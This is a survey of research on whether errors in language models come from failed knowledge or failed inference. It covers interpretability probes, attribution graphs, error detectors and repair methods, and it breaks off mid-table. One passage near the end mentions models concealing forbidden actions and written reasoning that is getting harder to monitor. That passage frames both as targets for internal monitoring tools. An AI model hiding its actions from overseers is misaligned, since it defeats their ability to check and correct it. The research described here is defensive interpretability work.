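When a system's written reasoning is missing or unreliable, an examiner with access to the weights can study the network's activity while it answers. If the network retrieved facts in one place and made inferences in another, the examiner could check which of the two had failed.

A language model passes text through a stack of *layers*, from lowest to highest. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them. In each layer, an *attention* mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens, then a *feed-forward network* transforms the information held at each token. Both add their results to a running total called the *residual stream*, and the model uses the final total to predict the next token.

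### Lower and higher layers

Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue that models retrieve knowledge mainly in the lower layers and reason mainly in the higher ones. They gave multiple-choice questions to 15 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One prompt asked for an immediate answer, which they call fast thinking, and the other asked the model to reason first, which they call slow thinking. They then defined:

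knowledge = accuracy of fast answers

reasoning = accuracy of slow answers − accuracy of fast answers

On MMLU, a large exam covering 57 subjects, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.3% with fast answers and 65.7% with slow ones, so reasoning added 5.4 points. That is the net gain after reasoning corrected wrong answers to 15.9% of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on another 10.4%. Across all the models, reasoning raised scores by an average of 19 points in mathematics but lowered them by 3 points in political science.

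These definitions don't cleanly separate knowledge from inference. A model can draw some conclusions within its layers before it writes anything, so a fast answer may already involve inference. The gain from slow thinking also includes facts that the model could recall only by reasoning, and Calderon and colleagues found that such facts are common.

Yang and colleagues compared the activity of each layer during fast and slow thinking, and published the results for two models, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. In both models, the lower layers behaved similarly under the two prompts, while the higher layers behaved differently. The researchers concluded that both kinds of thinking share a retrieval stage in the lower layers, and that slow thinking adds reasoning in the higher ones.

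The higher layers might also diverge because the model is about to write different words, either an answer or, if it has to reason first, the start of an explanation. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that late layers work mainly on the next token. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues would have had to disable some of the higher layers and check whether reasoning suffered more than recall. They acknowledge that their method is simplified and may not capture what happens inside the models.

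*Digital Metabolism* (2026) proposes making a model forget facts while keeping its logic. It assumes a similar division within the network, in which recalling a fact mostly activates neurons in the early and middle layers, while logical reasoning depends on attention and the late layers. But researchers looking for the neurons behind particular facts have not always found them in the early layers.

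### Strengthening the recall of a fact

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tests Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions that combine two facts. One question is who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice, a car. To answer, a model needs to recall that General Motors makes the car and that Mary Barra chairs General Motors. The researchers built 4,550 such questions and kept only those for which a model could state both facts separately, so the remaining errors were deployment failures as defined here.

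For each fact, they asked a simple question in several wordings and found the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the right answer, which they call *knowledge neurons*. In Mistral, the knowledge neurons for one example were in the middle and final layers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that knowledge is stored in the early layers.

When the models had to combine two facts without written reasoning, the relevant neurons were 8 to 13% less active on average than when the models answered about each fact alone. The researchers then multiplied the activity of the relevant neurons on questions a model had got wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that this corrected.

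| Neurons strengthened | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the first fact | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| For the second fact | 28.6 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| For both facts | 31.1 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| The same number of random neurons | 2.7 | 17.8 | 0.9 |

They also switched off the neurons for both facts on questions the models had got right. This made 64 to 92% of the answers wrong, compared with 4 to 26% when they switched off random neurons.

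The paper concludes that failed recall causes more than a third of reasoning errors. The three results in the "both facts" row average slightly more than a third, but strengthening random neurons also corrected some errors. Subtracting the random-neuron corrections leaves about 28% for Mistral, 17% for Llama 2 and 37% for Llama 3.

The second fact poses a further problem because its answer, Mary Barra, is also the answer to the whole question. The researchers chose its neurons because they help the model produce that name, so strengthening them would push the model towards the right answer even if it had recalled the fact correctly and failed at a later step. Results for the first fact are more informative because its answer, General Motors, is only an intermediate one. Strengthening its neurons corrected about a fifth of the errors in each model, well above the random rate for Mistral and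 Llama 3 but hardly above it for Llama 2.

Hu and colleagues could not tell from questioning alone whether Claude had retrieved Einstein's Nobel Prize before choosing Einstein. With an open model, an examiner could use the experiment's method to strengthen the neurons for the prize and see whether the answer changes. A change would suggest a failure of recall. If the answer stayed the same, the cause would remain unclear, because the examiner might have picked the wrong neurons or strengthened them too little. The method also assumes that a model uses the same neurons for a fact in simple and complex questions.

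The models also reached right answers in different ways. Without written reasoning, between 28 and 44% of their right answers came with unusually low activity in the neurons for at least one of the facts. The researchers call these cases shortcuts; an example is a direct association between the car and the final name. When they showed the models worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, the share fell to between 2 and 11%.

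### Removing memorised content

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorised material from general abilities across a whole network, rather than look for the neurons behind single facts. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Their method uses *curvature*, a measure of how sharply a model's errors increase when someone changes its weights in a particular direction.

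Changing the weights in a direction that damages one memorised passage may have no effect on other text. The curvature in that direction is high for the passage but low when averaged over many texts. A direction that the model uses for all kinds of text has moderate curvature on almost every text, so its average is higher. Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens, divided the weights of the feed-forward networks into components, and ranked the components by curvature.

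The ranking separated the two kinds of text. In layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text. The 10% of components with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text. The researchers then deleted low-curvature components and tested what the model could still do.

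| Ability | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages word for word | Much weaker |
| Answering factual questions from memory | Weaker |
| Arithmetic | Weaker |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | Largely unchanged |
| Logical reasoning | Largely unchanged, and sometimes better |

This is better evidence of a separation than the comparison of layers, because the researchers changed the network and observed the effect. A model that loses facts but keeps its logic can't be using exactly the same components for both.

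However, this division is awkward for diagnosis because it groups arithmetic with facts, although working out a calculation would normally count as inference. A model may remember that 3 × 7 is 21, or it may calculate the answer by a specialised method. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and recall both depend on narrowly used directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the particular calculation or fact. An examiner who traced an error to these components would not know whether the model had misremembered a fact or miscalculated.

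They also point out that a model may have memorised its rules of inference during training. This is the sceptic's difficulty again, since a faulty rule could count as either a knowledge error or an inference error. The deletion affected only the feed-forward networks, so it didn't test every place where inference might happen. Logic may have survived partly because attention performs some of the inference.

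Merullo and colleagues found the clearest signs of recitation in some early and some late layers, and think that memorised content is probably spread widely. Their results support a partial separation of functions, but not the simpler picture in which lower layers store knowledge and upper layers reason. The results also describe how removing many components affects a whole set of tasks, so they do little to explain a single wrong answer.

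### Tracing a single step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) examined individual steps of written reasoning. Using their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which comes mainly from Meta, they read the network's activity during a step much as a programmer reads the log of a crashed program.

The activity of an ordinary feed-forward network is hard to interpret, so CRV first replaces each one with a *transcoder*, which is trained to produce nearly the same outputs from the same inputs. A transcoder has a very large number of internal features, but only a few are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as multiplication.

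For each reasoning step, the program then works backwards from the model's output to find which features and input tokens influenced it most. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram in which each link shows how strongly one item affected another. The program removes the less important items, for example by keeping only those responsible for 80% of the influence on the output.

It then reduces the graph to a list of measurements, including how many features were active, how strongly and in which layers they were active, how densely they were connected, and how confident the model was in its output. A classifier that combines many small decision trees uses these measurements to predict whether the step is right or wrong.

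Zhao and colleagues measured success with *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong steps scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right steps scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong step has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong step and a right one, so AUROC is 75%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

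The researchers tested CRV on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with three tasks: evaluating true-or-false expressions, doing multi-step arithmetic, and solving school maths word problems. A program checked the steps in the first two. For the word problems, a larger Llama model judged each step, and the researchers checked many of its labels. The table gives AUROC in percent for classifiers trained on different problems, and the best score from ten other methods, which used the model's confidence or simpler readings of its internal activity.

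| Classifier trained on | True-or-false expressions | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

CRV did better than every other method when the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of problem. But when errors are rare, a method with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Only 0.2% of the steps in the true-or-false problems were wrong. To catch 95% of those errors, CRV also had to flag 79% of the correct steps. In a set of 100,000 steps, it would find 190 of the 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms. For arithmetic, CRV's false-alarm rate at the same detection rate was 37%, compared with 63% for the best alternative.

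The classifiers mostly failed on kinds of problems they weren't trained on. One trained on word problems scored slightly below chance on true-or-false expressions, and one trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than a simple measure based on the model's outputs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different traces. Traces that depended on the kind of error would help with diagnosis, but these may depend on the subject. The classifiers learned only to separate right steps from wrong ones, and the researchers did not label the wrong steps as false premises, invalid inferences or misreadings.

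Testing whether the traces differ by kind of error would require collecting several kinds of error on the same subject. For whale sharks, this would mean many wrong answers from classifying them as mammals and many from the "some fish" argument. If a classifier could tell these two groups apart, and then do the same for questions about bats or penguins, it would be detecting something about the kind of error itself.

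Zhao and colleagues also used the graph to repair a mistake in an arithmetic example. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It worked out that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early, added 7, and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. The researchers found a strongly active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplying and set it to zero. The model then added 14 and 7 to get 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

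These repairs show that the features influenced the answers, which a classifier's score alone could not show. They do not identify the kind of error the model made. The model had just written that it needed to follow the order of operations, and 7 × 14 is 98, so the faulty step contained no false statement about arithmetic. The model might have misread the brackets, or it might have understood them and misapplied the rule. Turning off the tendency to multiply would fix the answer either way.

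Zhao and colleagues call the repairs exploratory and say CRV requires too much computation for routine checking. CRV examines a modified copy of the model, in which transcoders only approximate the parts they replace. The researchers deliberately avoided reasoning models because their searching and backtracking would make individual steps harder to study. But those models produce the long written arguments that examiners most need help with.

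The connections between features contributed least to the method's performance in the arithmetic test. AUROC fell from 92.5% to 90.9% when the researchers left out measurements of the graph's shape, and to 88.3% when they left out the strength and influence of individual features. When they plotted all the measurements together, most wrong steps fell among the right ones, which suggests that many errors are close to correct computations.

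### One signal for wrong answers of every kind

The detector in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, published in August 2026, transferred much better between tasks. The researchers show a model a question with each of several possible answers and record the residual stream as the model reads them. The detector then scores each answer and picks the one with the highest score. It doesn't examine reasoning that a model has written.

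The method combines three readings: how the residual stream changes from layer to layer, which of 128 broad regions the state falls in at the end of the answer, and a more detailed record of the state's direction in several layers. An earlier method used only the changes between layers, but the same change can mean different things depending on where it starts.

The researchers trained the detector on one set of questions at a time and tested it on others. With Llama 3.1 8B, the detector trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, chose the right answer to 75.2% of the questions in seven other sets. The earlier method scored 63.2%, and a simple probe of a single layer scored 64.1%.

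They then tried it on four sets of factual statements. In the three FACTOR sets, a model has to pick out a true statement from false versions that differ in one fact. In VitaminC, it has to judge claims against supplied evidence. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. The last column shows the results of using no detector and taking the answer to which the model gives the highest probability.

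| Test | New detector | Changes between layers only | Single-layer probe | The model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 51.9 | 39.4 | 30.0 | 57.9 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.2 | 44.9 | 31.2 | 72.3 |
| FACTOR, expert | 69.5 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 74.6 |
| VitaminC | 67.1 | 57.6 | 62.3 | 65.1 |

The researchers conclude that a detector trained only on reasoning can identify factual errors and therefore detects something close to correctness in general. They found further support in the 128 regions, where every region that contained factual answers also contained answers to the reasoning questions.

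However, their training questions tested factual knowledge as well as reasoning. School science questions require facts about science, and CommonsenseQA, another training set, requires facts about everyday life. Many options in these sets are wrong because they conflict with such facts, so the detector had probably learned from many factual errors before it was tested on factual questions.

The factual tests are also an imperfect contrast. VitaminC supplies the evidence, so a model has to decide whether it supports the claim, which is closer to judging entailment than to recalling a fact. On the three FACTOR sets, which depend more on stored knowledge, the model's own probabilities did better than the detector. The regions that the two kinds of answer share carry little information in at least one case. On the expert set, guessing from the region alone classified statements as right or wrong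 with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for calling every statement wrong.

The wrong answers also came from the question sets, not from the model. A network may behave quite differently when it processes someone else's false statement than when it makes its own mistake. The researchers mention a related limit: they tested the detector only on choosing between answers, not on judging a single answer.

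If further work confirms a general signal for wrong answers, it could help an examiner notice an error, but not tell whether the error was in knowledge or inference. A detector based on it would react equally to "whale sharks are mammals" and to a bad argument from "some fish".

A signal shared by knowledge errors and inference errors wouldn't prove that they have the same cause. The signal might reflect a conflict between "whale sharks are warm-blooded" and other information stored in the network, whether the statement came from a false belief or a faulty inference step. The signal would then come after the error, and the false belief and the faulty step could still lie in different parts of the network.

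The two detectors' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. CRV examines the influences behind steps that a model wrote itself, mostly in mathematics, while the August detector examines the states that follow from supplied answers. Neither is designed to separate knowledge errors from inference errors. Simhi and colleagues tried to make a related distinction, using probes to detect errors made despite knowledge, but the probes mislabelled too many answers to be reliable for diagnosing an individual one.

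### Recognising recall and deduction

An examiner might do better by reading from the network's internal activity what the model was doing when it went wrong. Jeong and colleagues trained probes to recognise eight reasoning operations, including recall and deduction, from that activity. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B solve mathematics problems and problems that require theorems. GPT-5 labelled the operation in each passage of the models' correct solutions.

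For Qwen3-8B, the probes reached an average AUROC of 93.7%. Passages of recall and deduction tend to use different phrases, but a classifier given only the text scored lower, at 84.9%. One given only each passage's position in the solution scored 71.8%. The probes also gave different readings for the same word depending on the operation it belonged to. When the researchers blocked the model's access to the 30 tokens before a passage, the signal for the operation weakened at the start of the passage, so the signal depended partly on the preceding reasoning.

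Recall and deduction were both easiest to recognise in the middle layers. The August detector worked best on reasoning questions when applied to the middle third of the network, and simple classifiers trained on the factual sets did best between layers 12 and 16 of 32. These results don't support the idea that knowledge and reasoning occupy separate layers, although the layer where researchers can detect a signal isn't necessarily the one that produced it. Recall and deduction seem to differ more in their patterns of activity than in their location.

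Jeong and colleagues then applied the same probes to solutions with wrong answers, comparing passages that contained errors with sound passages of the same kinds. AUROC was 95.5% for the faulty passages and 97.1% for the sound ones, so the probes could usually recognise an operation even when the model performed it badly. The signal weakened most clearly for deduction and arithmetic, and hardly at all for recall.

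The result for recall is what one would expect from false beliefs. A model may retrieve a falsehood in the same way it retrieves a truth, with different contents. If so, an examiner can't identify a knowledge error from the form of the activity, and still needs a reliable source of facts to check what the model retrieved against.

The probes could help diagnose an error when combined with such a check. In the pond example, a model states that the circumference of a circle is πr² and then calculates correctly. If an examiner identifies that statement as the first mistake and a probe classifies the passage as recall, the natural diagnosis is a knowledge error. If the first mistake is in a passage that the probe classifies as deduction, an inference error is more likely.

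A probe might correctly classify "so whale sharks are warm-blooded" as deduction even when the error comes from an earlier false belief. If the system never writes that belief down, the probe has no earlier passage to classify.

The probes also inherit the weaknesses of their labels. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, and it sometimes disagreed with the human annotators. A high score shows that the network's activity corresponds to the function a passage appears to have, but not that the passage produced the answer, so a premise added afterwards to justify an answer might still look like recall. Jeong and colleagues leave detecting reasoning failures to future work.

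### Reading intermediate concepts

When an answer has no written steps, a more direct approach is to translate the network's activity into words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), a collection of preliminary results from the AI company Anthropic, describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activity would affect the model's later output, and uses these estimates to list the concepts that the layer represents.

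The original lens averages these effects over many positions in many texts, some of which add mostly noise. The new version groups similar patterns of activity, averages each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in reasoning. On the Holden Caprice question, an examiner would hope to see "General Motors" before the model names a chairperson. On the whale shark question, "mammal" would suggest a false belief, while "whale" alone might suggest a misreading.

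This reading would still need other evidence. The words "whale shark" could activate the concept "mammal" by association without the model relying on it, just as a person may think of a wrong answer and reject it. The examiner would have to suppress the concept and see whether the answer changed, as Zhao and colleagues did with multiplication.

Anthropic now has more reason to develop these tools. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If newer models write out less of their reasoning, examiners who depend on the text will miss more of what led to an answer.

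The same update, published on 3 December 2026, explains why the team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully describing how a network works. The team now favours research that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. Its main targets are misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text and the causes of unwanted actions, such as a model's attempts to conceal something it was not allowed to do. Ordinary factual mistakes are a different problem, but investigating either requires knowing what influenced the model's output.

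Because written reasoning may become less revealing, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly. These tools still need work, so an examiner who reads "mammal" in the middle layers should also ask the system how whale sharks breathe.

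## Whether the diagnosis predicts which repair works

People who run an AI system usually care more about stopping an error than about what happened inside the system. That suggests classifying errors by what fixes them. Suppose a system says that whale sharks are warm-blooded. The mistake counts as a knowledge error if the system corrects itself once a user tells it that they are fish, as an inference error if it corrects itself after thinking for longer, and as a misreading of the question if it answers correctly when the user asks about *Rhincodon typus*, the whale shark's scientific name.

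This definition doesn't require anyone to judge the written reasoning or access the network. But a repair can work even when the error had a different cause from the one the repair was meant to address. For example, the scientific name might also help a system that had read the question correctly but inferred from the common name that a whale shark is a kind of whale.

If people can diagnose an error only after a repair has worked, the diagnosis can't help them choose the repair. The practical view is therefore useful only if they can diagnose the error beforehand and the diagnosis predicts which repair will work.

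### What each repair should cure

| Repair | Errors it should cure | What else it can cure |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying facts in the prompt or retrieving them from documents | Knowledge errors | Recall and deployment failures; inference errors, if the facts suggest the right method |
| Training on more facts | Knowledge errors | Recall failures, if repetition makes a fact easier to recall |
| More thinking or repeated attempts | Inference errors and slips | Recall failures; any error on a question with few possible answers, by luck |
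| Training on reasoning | Inference errors | Recall failures |
| Rewording the question | Misreadings | Recall failures |

Recall failures appear in every row of the table. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many stored facts, and most of the errors that Kim and colleagues corrected by rewording were probably recall failures too. The label an error gets could therefore depend on which repair someone tries first. For example, supplying profiles eliminated almost all of Claude's errors on Scientist QA, but longer reasoning also eliminated most of them.

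### Errors that another attempt can correct

In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Lee, Kang and colleagues turn the practical view into a measurement. They stop a model partway through its written reasoning and let it continue from there eight separate times. If at least one continuation reaches the right answer, they call that point an *execution bottleneck*, meaning the model can reach the answer by its own reasoning but does so unreliably. If none does, they call it a *knowledge bottleneck*, meaning the model needs information it can't reliably recall, work out or use by thinking further.

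Execution and knowledge bottlenecks don't correspond exactly to inference and knowledge errors. A model that recalls the decisive fact in one continuation out of eight has an execution bottleneck, although its problem is recall. If a model always draws the same bad conclusion, it has a knowledge bottleneck even when it knows every fact.

The label also depends on the number of attempts. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

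chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that 2% of continuations succeed.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.28 |
| 64 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 0.92 |

For the same point in the same text, a researcher would probably report a knowledge bottleneck after 16 attempts but an execution bottleneck after 128.

Lee and colleagues checked how often this happens with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by running 64 continuations from each of 160 points in failed attempts. At 76 of these points, none of the first eight continuations succeeded, but at 28 of the 76 (37%) a later one did. The researchers reply that their categories describe what a model can do with limited thinking, not what is absent from its weights. This definition is reasonable as long as anyone who reports a label also reports the number of attempts.

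Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once in eight attempts, so almost every error on a multiple-choice test would look like an execution bottleneck. The researchers avoided this by asking their science questions without answer options. The method would still not work for a yes-or-no question such as "Is a whale shark warm-blooded?", because a model guessing at random would nearly always give the correct answer, "no", at least once in eight attempts.

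In tests on eight Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the researchers also found that the label predicted which repair worked better. At knowledge bottlenecks, they inserted a prompt to reconsider (such as "Wait, let me double-check"), a hint about the problem, or a hint about an unrelated problem. Unrelated hints did little, prompts to reconsider helped modestly, and relevant hints helped much more. Relevant hints were still far better than prompts to reconsider at the 28 points where more attempts had changed the label. In a separate experiment on the models' own hesitations, reconsidering helped mainly at execution bottlenecks.

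However, the hints were not always facts. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved each problem and then wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer. For maths problems, the hint usually described the key strategy. A model that needs the strategy may already know every theorem involved, so its error could be in inference. The experiment shows that outside help works better than reconsidering at these points, but it does not show that the models lacked a belief about the world.

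In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose where to restart the model by finding where its reasoning went wrong. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, on competition maths problems. Gemini 3 Pro marked each passage of the model's reasoning as valid or invalid, and people checked its work. More than 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the text. They then restarted failed attempts from the last valid passage, without adding any information. For more than 20% of these attempts, at least one new continuation reached the right answer.

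Missing knowledge can't explain those failures, because the model later succeeded using what it already knew. Lucky guesses are also an unlikely explanation for the later successes, at least on the AIME, one of the two competitions, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The failures the model never recovered from are harder to interpret, because it might have lacked a theorem or might have succeeded with more attempts.

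Zhu and colleagues also built a repair called GUARD, which doesn't diagnose the kind of error. When the model becomes unusually uncertain at the start of a step, GUARD tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the least uncertainty. Across eight benchmarks, it raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 51.3% to 59.8%. On GPQA, graduate-level science questions that the researchers class as domain knowledge, the same model improved from 44.4% to 56.6%, but a larger model, QwQ-32B, fell from 56.1% to 54.5%. The need for specialist knowledge was therefore a poor predictor of whether another attempt would help.

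### Giving a model the facts

In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite repair. They combined ten science benchmarks into a test called SciReas and developed KRUX, a method for supplying knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 works through a question, then extracts general facts from its reasoning, leaving out anything specific to the question. The researchers put those facts in another model's prompt. They interpret any improvement as evidence of a knowledge bottleneck and any remaining errors as limits in reasoning.

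The table shows the percentage of GPQA questions that two small models answered correctly before and after training on worked reasoning in maths and science.

| Model | Without DeepSeek-R1's facts | With DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on reasoning | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reasoning | 39.4 | 54.7 |

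Supplying facts helped more than training did, and the gain from doing both was roughly the sum of the separate gains. This is what we would expect if supplying facts fixed knowledge errors and training fixed inference errors.

Another experiment by the researchers makes this interpretation doubtful. They trained versions of both models on maths alone, extracted facts from those versions' reasoning about science, and gave the facts to the original models. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult exam, the original Qwen scored 63.7% with these facts and 59.0% with facts from its own reasoning. For Llama, the scores were 53.9% and 47.7%. Yet the original models did about as well as the maths-trained ones when the researchers asked them about these facts directly. On the MMLU-Pro facts, the original Qwen answered 82.5% correctly and the maths-trained version 81.5%.

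So the original models already held most of the facts, yet they still did better when the prompt included the right ones. Under KRUX, this improvement would count as evidence of a knowledge bottleneck, but many of the errors it fixed must have been recall or deployment failures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment can't tell whether a fact was absent or the model failed to retrieve it. They add that supplying the key facts may just narrow the search for a solution. Choosing which facts matter is part of reasoning, so whoever supplies them does some of the reasoning for the model.

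The trained models still got about 45% of the GPQA questions wrong when given DeepSeek-R1's facts, and the cause of these errors is also unclear. Some may reflect poor reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1 may have left out a necessary fact or given a wrong one.

The researchers did find one case where the judges' diagnosis matched the repair that worked. They collected 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini answered wrongly with little thinking but correctly with a lot. In a sample, human reviewers attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge, and a model judge put the figure at 91%. Some of these questions could still depend on facts that the models recall only by thinking. Others could have been included by luck, because with one attempt at each setting, a question that a model gets right half the time at both has a one in four chance of qualifying.

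### When the facts are not enough

The KRUX experiments supplied the same facts whether or not a model needed them. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) first tested which facts each model lacked. Their benchmark, TRACK, has 500 questions each on recent Wikipedia facts, programming and maths. They broke every question into single facts and asked each model about each fact ten times. If the right answer was not the model's most frequent one, they counted the fact as missing. They then asked the full question again and supplied exactly the missing facts.

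The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after.

| Model | Wikipedia | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6 → 34.0 | 29.3 → 27.1 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 → 90.9 | 24.3 → 26.3 | 58.6 → 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8 → 93.7 | 48.0 → 49.2 | 94.0 → 98.7 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the diagnosis predicted very well which repair would work for Qwen and GPT-4.1 mini. Supplying the missing facts raised Qwen's score from 4.5% to 83.6% on a stricter measure, which also requires the reasoning to use every necessary fact. But Llama barely improved, although it was also missing facts and received them in the same way. Knowing that a model lacks facts is therefore not enough to predict that supplying them will work, because the model also has to use them.

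Feng and colleagues found two reasons why supplied facts fail to help. The model may ignore them or keep relying on an outdated belief that contradicts them, or it may use every fact and still reason incorrectly. When o4-mini wrote programs with the missing facts supplied and extended thinking on, its reasoning used all the necessary facts for 77.0% of the problems, but it both used them and produced a working program for only 40.6%. In nearly half of the cases where it used the facts, it therefore needed some other repair.

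The maths results are weaker evidence about knowledge. Many of the "facts" in that part of the benchmark are intermediate results, such as the length of the third side of a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 5 and another side of 3. A model that gets this wrong may know Pythagoras's theorem but have miscalculated, in which case supplying the length would do part of the calculation for it.

How a model receives the facts also matters. Putting them in the prompt raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions to 90.9%, but training it on the same facts left it at 16.8%. Both are repairs for missing knowledge, and the diagnosis did not predict which would work. When the prompt contained the missing facts for all 500 questions at once, Qwen's stricter score fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1 mini's stayed at 70.8%. A search tool that returns a lot of irrelevant text may therefore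 fail to fix a knowledge error even if the results include the right fact.

One repair can also make another less effective. With the facts in the prompt, turning on extended thinking reduced Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy from 90.9% to 51.2%, though it made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Training on one kind of question

Developers can sort training questions by whether they test knowledge or reasoning, even though they can't diagnose every error before they train a model. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to do this on medical questions that experts had labelled. Its labels matched the experts' on 81% of 100 test questions, compared with 79% for a medical specialist who labelled the same questions. Reasoning questions often describe a patient in detail, which makes them longer,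 so a classifier that used only question length reached 72%.

The study's classifier labelled only 32.8% of the questions in 11 medical benchmarks as reasoning. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (2026), the published version of the study, concludes that such benchmarks largely measure recall.

If the type of question predicted the repair, step-by-step reasoning would help most with reasoning questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did the opposite.

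| Method | Knowledge questions, % right | Reasoning questions, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 56.9 | 40.7 |
| Retrieved examples | 57.3 | 43.5 |

Retrieval helped with both types of error, but it supplied more than missing knowledge. The program retrieved two similar questions with their reasoning and answers, so the model could copy a method as well as a fact.

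Thapa and colleagues then compared training methods. They started with a version of Llama already trained on worked medical examples and trained it further on 7,627 difficult questions. These were either all reasoning questions, all knowledge questions or a random mixture of the two. The further training used either worked solutions or reinforcement learning.

| Extra training | Knowledge questions, % right | Reasoning questions, % right |
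|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 47.1 |
| Worked solutions, reasoning questions | 60.5 | 49.1 |
| Worked solutions, knowledge questions | 60.1 | 47.1 |
| Worked solutions, mixture | 60.0 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning questions | 63.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, knowledge questions | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixture | 62.6 | 48.9 |

In training on worked solutions, extra reasoning questions raised the reasoning score by two points, as expected if the diagnosis predicts the repair, but extra knowledge questions did not raise the knowledge score. Under reinforcement learning, the type of training question hardly mattered. Even the reasoning questions raised the knowledge score more (3.1 points) than the reasoning score (1.9). The starting reasoning score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the small differences between the training sets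 may be due to chance.

Thapa and colleagues suggest, much as Wu and colleagues did, that reinforcement learning teaches a model to abandon irrelevant or inaccurate lines of thought.

This is a weaker test of diagnosis than TRACK because the type of question doesn't determine the type of error. A model can miss a knowledge question by misreading it, or a reasoning question because it lacks information about the disease, so many errors would be mislabeled even if every question were sorted correctly.

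### Diagnosing first and then repairing

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnosis followed by repair on systems that search for documents while they reason. After a system gives a wrong answer, a diagnostic model reads the full record of its searches and reasoning, finds the earliest fault and assigns one of four labels, each of which leads to a different repair.

| Diagnosis | What went wrong | Repair |
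|---|---|---|
| Format error | The answer means the right thing but has the wrong form | Rewrite the answer |
| Reasoning error | The documents contained the necessary facts, but the system drew a wrong conclusion | Reason again from the last good step, without a new search |
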